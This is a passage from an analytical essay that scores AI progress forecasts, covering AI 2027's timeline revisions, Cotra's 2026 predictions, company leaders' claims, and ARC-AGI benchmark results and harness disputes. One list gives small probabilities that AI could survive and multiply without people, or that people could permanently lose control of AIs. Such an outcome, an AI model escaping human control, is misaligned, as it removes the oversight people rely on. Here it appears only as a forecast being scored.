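Later evidence supports titotal's caution about the model more than any particular date. The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had added time for mistakes he hadn't found, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. By then the AI Futures Project was also looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what horizon full coding automation requires, or whether any finite horizon would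 be enough, and that disagreements about the curve's shape lead to vastly different predictions.

### How 2025 compared with the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It estimates a pace for each measure, where 100% means that progress kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. Its overall estimate is about 65%.

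| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The scenario's forecast for the software benchmark was much too high. The best score was about 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5, so a prediction of no change would have been more accurate.

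Whether the forecast for time horizons was accurate depends on which version is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty graph. A reader who relied on the graph in April 2025 could reasonably judge the forecast too fast, although the model's simulations were about right. The forecast for 2026 will be just as hard to judge, because the versions differ widely. In a typical simulation from the original model that matches the scenario, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of the year. The equivalent figure in the newer AI Futures Model is about a year. The longest 80% horizon METR had reported by May was three hours.

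The scenario's least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research. Second Thoughts points out that the actual figure was only 17% of the predicted one, and objects that the overall 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores, data center construction and similar measures, which are poor measures of practical ability. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project blames its starting estimate. It published the scenario before METR found that AI tools had slowed some experienced programmers down, so it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. The 17% figure may therefore understate how much AI improved during 2025, but AI was still less useful than the scenario predicted.

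The descriptive predictions did better. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or book trips, but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. But descriptive predictions leave more to the grader's judgment. On the project's graph, a fictional model called Agent-1 had an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month. No real AI had come close, so one reader asked why Lifland and Kokotajlo had marked most of the predictions about Agent-1 as correct. Another reader had taken "frequently updated" to mean that companies would retrain their models every day or week, and would have marked that prediction lower.

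*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more generous. It found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario. But the scenario had been public for only about six months by then, so a one-month delay means events moved at roughly 83% of the predicted pace. The reviewer also called these predictions the easiest to verify.

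The figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction is 84%. They consider the last two figures worse indicators, but they had to choose a method after the results were in. In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. New results, especially on revenue, justified some of the increase, but the project had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, as out of date. Comparing 65% with the later range therefore exaggerates how much actual progress caught up with the predictions.

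### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project replaced its model at the end of 2025 and adopted a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Cotra's parity threshold for AI research is similar but covers all of a company's technical staff. In November 2026 the project focused on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that has one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

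| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Not directly comparable | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move toward earlier dates. After seeing METR's revised tasks and several new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

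The faster pace of doubling mattered more than the lower target. Starting from a horizon of one hour, AI needs about 12.5 doublings to reach three working years. That takes 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one, a saving of 19 months. Lowering the target to one year saves only another six months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The amount above 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time moves the date a good deal:

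| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study | April 2030 |
| The amount above 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Both measurements of current uplift have known biases. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. A third method, which extrapolated AI companies' revenue, gave a date close to the other two. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But he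 supplied all the guesses, so the methods aren't fully independent.

The medians do not show how uncertain the three forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. Halstead's median was January 2029.

### The November 2026 revision

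Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed to calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
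|---|---|
| Extend the growth of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

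All of the forecasters now expected the milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulated futures reach a multiplier of 1.7 by November 2026, and the forecast uses only those. That is sound if the model is right and an unlikely future has occurred, but much less so if the model left something out. Lifland and colleagues think it probably did, though they haven't established what. The 1.7 is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3, if AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI's contribution would be a multiplier of only about 1.2.

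Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The more important objection is that METR studied progress inside an AI company, not the step after automated AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think that AI will then need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

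Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people were reacting late to things Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed, and that some were now overreacting. Other forecasters still disagree widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while Ege Erdil expects it to take longer.

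The size of these revisions is more worrying than their changes in direction, since new evidence can move a forecast either way. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and then his forecast for a harder milestone moved from around the end of 2028 into 2027. Anyone using these dates to plan can expect the next revision to be large too.

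### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's predictions of January 2026 are easier to score, because most are due on December 31. Her record for 2025 was mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in AI Digest's survey, but predicted only $17 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the result was about $30.5 billion. For 2026 she gave these medians, with a 60% chance that each result would fall within the range shown:

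| Measure | January 2026 | Median for December | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Combined annualized revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
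| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | 4.4 points | 4 points | −10 to 8 points |

Cotra based her time horizon forecast on the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which leads to almost 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. By March 5, seven weeks after the forecast, METR had published its result for Opus 4.6, and Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, far above her original 80th percentile.

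The original question may never have a clear answer, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra had anticipated this problem, and her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure, which she put at about 40 hours "in reality".

The other technical forecasts look better. The AI Futures Project put the Epoch index at 161 in August, rising by 15 points a year, which would bring it to about 167 by the end of December. Cotra could be nearly right about the index but well off on FrontierMath, one of its benchmarks, where she expected a score of roughly 80% and AI reached 94% in September. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in revenue in July, so the total will probably exceed her median forecast.

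Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five fields, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed them on August 13 in another post in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | 80% task | August | 20% task | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | Not done |
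| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a text game as good as a named classic, with ten hours of play | Clearly not done |
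| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

AI systems had two clear successes. In June, Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and in July, several systems got perfect scores at the olympiad. On the strategy game, specially adapted agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

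The logistics tasks are the closest to orchestration, and they show how hard it can be to judge whether AI can do even a familiar task. Planning a birthday party means finding a date, inviting people, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. Cotra thought that AI had every component ability, but she could find no example of an AI doing the whole job. Two AI models that helped her with the review gave different answers about whether an AI had done it without anyone recording it. It might also be possible only with more preparation and expense than a child's party is worth. She was much surer that no AI had planned a wedding, because companies have an obvious incentive to sell the service and she would have heard about the first one. She expected poor reliability and judgment to be serious obstacles in a project of that size.

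By August, AI had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures. Cotra considered her prediction about a journal paper beaten "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Others replied that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September strengthened the case that AI could do the mathematics, but didn't settle whether it could write the paper. Cotra's original words were "write a paper", so on a strict reading the prediction still requires one.

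In August, a strict judge would have counted two tasks as done, and a generous one would have added the visual novel and the journal paper. If the year had ended then, both would have calculated a Brier score of 0.22, because counting the visual novel would have improved the score by exactly as much as counting the paper would have worsened it. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but AI had more than four months left. If AI also completed the party and short film tasks by December, the generous judge's score would improve to 0.10.

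Overall, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so one she had expected to take 12 months would take eight or nine. Mathematics was well ahead, games slightly ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. She gave two reasons not to extend this to AI as a whole. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. And in January, people whose judgment she respects had told her the predictions were probably too bold.

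She also gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes by the end of 2026:

- 10% that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress
- 5% that AI would outdo the leading expert in every field
- 2.5% that AI could survive and multiply without people
- 0.5% that people would permanently lose control of a population of AIs

None of the events had happened by early December. Such low probabilities get good Brier scores when the events don't happen, but one year without them is too little evidence to tell whether 10% was a better forecast than 1% or 20%.

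Other forecasters also concluded in 2026 that they had been too cautious. One forecaster at Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, nearly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. The forecaster described such guesses as unstable.

### What company leaders predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years. For Anthropic's Dario Amodei, they cite a Wall Street Journal item whose headline says only that AI "could surpass human intelligence by 2027". The wording matters because a forecast that something could happen is almost impossible to prove wrong.

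In a January 2025 blog post, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The forecast has some support in programming, where Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, but general-purpose assistants had few users. Because Altman wrote "may", neither result could have proved him wrong.

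In March 2025 Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He gave a deadline and a number but didn't specify whose code. The prediction was wrong for programmers as a whole by September, but closer for Anthropic and some of its customers, where Amodei said in October that it had come true. Even there, the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of how much faster people were working. The average employee in Anthropic's 2026 survey reported a fourfold speedup in coding, but by then METR's study of other programmers had found a speedup of at most 20%.

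Anthropic made the most useful of the three predictions that same month, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In an earlier essay, Amodei had defined this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but considers it unlikely to come true and calls for a more precise definition and earlier checkpoints. The deadline has not passed. AI's results in mathematics meet the description for that field, but its difficulties with weddings and other long practical projects suggest that it doesn't yet meet the rest.

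### Does skill at technical forecasts carry over?

Kokotajlo's reputation began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Cleo Nardo was not involved in either scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, separates the claims that held up from those that didn't, partly by using Kokotajlo's own comments:

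| Type of claim | Held up | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then become agents and teams of agents; the largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | None listed |
| Commercial | By 2023, revenue can repay training runs costing over $100 million; 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | None listed |
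| Political and cultural | Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | A surge of AI propaganda; separate internets for different ideologies; feeds and censorship that sort people into bubbles; AI that changes people's political views |

By this count, all four technical and commercial claims held up, but only one of the five political and cultural claims did. The story predicted both step-by-step reasoning and teams of agents before any company sold them, which is impressive for a forecast made more than a year before ChatGPT.

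The result can't be turned into a score because Kokotajlo told a single story without probabilities, so readers can't tell a confident prediction from an illustrative detail. Nardo also chose which claims to list. People still discuss this story largely because so much of it came true. If 100 people had written stories about 2026 and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, about five would have succeeded, and readers would have forgotten most of the others. Kokotajlo's second scenario is better evidence of skill because it attracted attention before anyone knew how it would turn out. Its technical predictions have so far been somewhat too fast but roughly in the right order.

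*AI 2027* has the same weakness outside technology. In its scenario, China brings its AI developers together and concentrates their computing power by mid-2026. Nardo noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently in December. The AI Futures Project concedes that the section was largely wrong, although its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close. The scenario's largest error in the August grading was on public interest in AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the project had chosen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. They may be right, but they would have had less reason to question the survey if it had shown a rise.

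Nardo thinks that forecasters like Kokotajlo did well by taking steady trends seriously even when they led to strange conclusions, and that this method fails in politics, where there is often no trend to extend, as with whether the United States and China will negotiate. The record fits this explanation, though it rests on two scenarios with the same lead author. Forecasts can also go wrong where there is a trend. Cotra's worst error for 2025 was on revenue, which does follow one.

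If Nardo is right that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, good technical forecasters will have less of an advantage in predicting when milestones actually arrive. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has partly avoided this problem by forecasting when milestones would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Its forecasters can concentrate on the subject they know best, but if companies or governments do slow AI down, a missed date will no longer count clearly against them.

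## Forecasts tested on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Many of the forecasts by Kokotajlo and Cotra concern practical work such as programming. The three ARC-AGI benchmarks test abstract reasoning more directly, with puzzles whose rules the solver has never seen. AI took five years to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The scores are exact and public, but judging a forecast that AI would match people still depends on which people, which software and how much spending the forecaster had in mind.

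### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, explained the idea behind them in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to win 90% of their matches at a new board game, one after 20 practice matches and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

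Measuring this requires tasks that are new to every solver and need only knowledge everyone has. Chollet's puzzles rely on basic ideas about objects, counting, geometry and purposeful movement, and avoid language. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The solver usually sees three to five examples and has two attempts to produce the right grid.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle with only two examples. The "before" grids contain red line segments, and the "after" grids also contain light-blue diamonds. A solver might start with the rule "add diamonds", which leaves out where they go. Comparing the examples shows that each diamond surrounds a red line and is symmetric about it. The solver then has to draw diamonds around lines in a new arrangement, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.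 The next puzzle might require cutting a colored checkerboard out of a gray background, so practice at drawing diamonds would help little.

### ARC-AGI-1: five slow years and a jump

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | Best contest entry | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| Late 2024 | Best open-source contest entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, $26 per puzzle | 75.7% |
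| December 2024 | o3 preview, $4,560 per puzzle | 87.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.88 per puzzle | 93.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |

The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The leading entries of 2024 gave a neural network extra training on each puzzle before it answered. Language models scored far below both. A straight line through GPT-3's 0% and GPT-4o's 5% would have reached 85% in 2088, but o3 passed 85% within the year.

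Chollet's explanation, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), treats a language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves the program that fits, which works for familiar tasks but not for a puzzle that needs a new combination of programs. He speculated that o3 found new combinations by searching through many possible lines of reasoning. For the more expensive result, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

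Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) opened in October 2024 and drew 12 forecasters. Their median was August 2025, with a 25% chance that AI would get there by mid-February 2025 and a 25% chance that it would take until March 2026 or later. How well they did depends on what counts as a valid score:

- If any amount of spending is allowed, AI reached 85% in December 2024, earlier than three-quarters of the forecast distribution.
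- If the whole test may cost no more than $10,000, as on ARC Prize's public leaderboard at the time, AI reached it around the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle. That is within the middle half of the distribution.
- Under the rules of the prize contest, which required a cheap program that ran offline, nobody reached it before the organizers switched to ARC-AGI-2.

The headline scores also don't show whether o3 matched people, because they come from different sets of puzzles. Online workers averaged 77% on the public puzzles, while the cheaper version of o3 scored 75.7% on a partly secret set. On the same public puzzles as the workers, the cheaper version scored 82.8% and the expensive one 91.5%.

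Chollet also forecast that AI would become competitive with people on cost "within a fairly short timeline". ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 was competitive by February 2026, at less than half that price. Chollet was right, but it is hard to give him much credit because he gave no date.

### ARC-AGI-2: a low score that lasted a year

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid format but made the rules harder to combine. A puzzle might require several steps, each depending on the previous result, or use a rule that changes with the context. People took about five minutes on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

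Before ARC-AGI-2 was released, Chollet predicted that it might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with heavy computing, while "a smart human" would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3% at its medium setting. Chollet was right that o3 would struggle, but the word "potentially" made his forecast almost impossible to refute, and his 30% figure was ten times the actual score. That result also didn't test his exact claim, because the released o3 was a different model from the preview and failed to answer most puzzles at its highest setting.

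| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |

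In early 2026 there were still reasons to doubt that AI had learned to reason in several steps. Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two or three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules, and asked whether spending $7 to $14 per puzzle only hid the problem in the best models. Contest entries, which had to be cheap, seemed to support them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, gives the winner's cost as $0.20 per puzzle, and the winner scored only 24%.

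Both parts of the argument failed within the year. By November, GPT-6.2 scored only 2.7 points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Cheap systems improved even more. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest and that Yi-Chia Chen's system won with 91.25%. A model with only 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached 36% on the contest's public leaderboard.

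*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which scored 87.22% on that leaderboard. Several agents separately write programs to transform the grids and test those programs on the examples. A further stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder compressed an open-source language model to run on four modest graphics processors for at most 12 hours. ARC Prize (2025) had anticipated this general direction a year earlier. It predicted that systems that repeatedly check and improve their answers would advance AI reasoning in 2026, but did not forecast a score.

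A forecast that someone would win the ARC-AGI Grand Prize in 2026 would have been even less informative, because it was nearly certain to come true. In 2024 and 2025 a team had to reach 85% to win. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that 2026 was the last year for these puzzles, so the top team would receive the prize whatever its score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won this first Grand Prize.

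### Which people solved ARC-AGI-2?

The average participant in ARC Prize's tests scored 60%, but the published human baseline is 100% because it combines different people's successes. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

A group can reach 100% even if all its members are average. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹, or 99.8%. An AI that solves 60% of the puzzles would do just as well if testers ran it ten times and required only two successes. In practice, people tend to fail on the same hard puzzles, as do repeated runs of an AI, so neither would do quite this well. Even so, matching the panel is a much harder test for one AI than matching one person.

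| Human standard | Score to match | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 60% | By February 2026 |
| Chollet's guess for a smart person | Over 95% | November 2026 |
| Panel | 100% | Not by early December 2026 |

A 2025 prediction that "AI will match people on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026" has come true by two of these standards but not yet by the other. The average is the most natural reading of "people", but that figure isn't settled. Vahdati and colleagues also report that about 75% of the people who attempted each puzzle solved it, which would raise the standard by 15 points. AI had passed that higher standard too by February 2026.

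### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the static puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys and sometimes click a mouse, and gets no instructions. To win, the player has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Each game opens with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games don't require delegation, so they test planning but not orchestration as a whole.

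The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it on their first try, starting with the fewest actions, and takes the middle person as the baseline. If there are two in the middle, it takes the one who needed more actions. If the baseline is h actions and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with h/a limited to 1.15. Later levels count for more. The table works through an invented game:

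| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 4.42 out of 15, or 29%, even though the AI finished four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline. An AI can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 because it takes more actions than the baseline, even if it can play the games.

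This scoring is one way to turn Chollet's definition into a number, but it measures efficiency only by the number of actions taken. The *ARC-AGI-3* report mentions time, computing power and risk as other resources an intelligent player might save, but it doesn't score them. An AI can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the games came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%. There was still no progress in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* and its later announcements show what happened next:

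| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |

In May there was no trend to extend. By July there was one, but the forecast depended on the last model included. Extending the logits from March through GPT-5.6 gives 27% for the day of Astra's release, and extending them through Claude Opus 5 gives 65%, though the two models came out 15 days apart. The 65% forecast is close to Astra's score with the standard harness, but both forecasts are far below its other score.

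ARC-AGI-2 scores were not a good guide to ARC-AGI-3 scores either. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 84% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% and 2.6%. The list doesn't include the harness used for each model, and differences in harness may account for some of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat all abstract reasoning tasks as one ability and forecast them together.

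In the *ARC-AGI-3* report, ARC Prize predicted that 2026 would bring significant progress in harnesses and that companies would build the most general ideas into their models. Both predictions proved largely right. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a harness in which existing Claude models write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Two months later, ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, without such a harness, reduced games to logical rules and invented its own shorthand to plan moves. The report was much less useful as a guide to timing. It described ARC-AGI-3 as the only benchmark of general agentic intelligence that AI had not saturated as of March 2026, and AI saturated it less than six months later.

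### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both September scores. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features designed by the model's developer.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 had done so badly at simple games when it could solve open problems in mathematics. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning, and summarizing the history instead of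 cutting it, raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. Ordinary users of OpenAI's products get both features.

ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because it considers general intelligence to be the ability to handle problems nobody has prepared the system for. A developer who knows the games can write useful strategies into a harness, and the score then reflects the developer's intelligence. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a Duke University harness, built with knowledge of three of the public games, that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also wants to test every model under the same conditions, which is difficult if each company designs part of the test software.

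The Duke result is a good reason to distrust harnesses built for these games, but weak evidence against OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about the games. The comparison with people also supports those settings, because under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to give people and AI the same procedure, and human players don't forget their thoughts after every move. Astra scored 99.9% on games the public had not seen, so the gain was not limited to games its developers could study.

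Even the case against the Duke harness has weakened, because the idea behind it was apparently more general than the uneven results in April suggested. The harness let the model use code to search a record of its past actions. Faisal reports that in December Alexis Fox, one of the harness's creators, and co-authors won ARC Prize's top award for a paper on giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

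The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models' ability to decide what to write down. With it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With the harness that preserves reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, and ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. A forecast about which company would have the best model on ARC-AGI-3 at the end of the year could therefore resolve either way, depending on the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". For a forecast that AI will match people at unfamiliar games, the score with preserved reasoning is better evidence, because that harness tests the system people would use.

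### Four verdicts on one forecast

The harness is only one of the conditions a forecast about ARC-AGI-3 needs. Take the prediction "AI will reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026":

| Condition | Best relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning preserved between moves | 100% | True |
| Standard harness | 81.2% | False |
| Open-source system running offline in the contest | 72.56% | False |
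| September runs of GPT-6 Astra costing $10,000 or less | None | No score |

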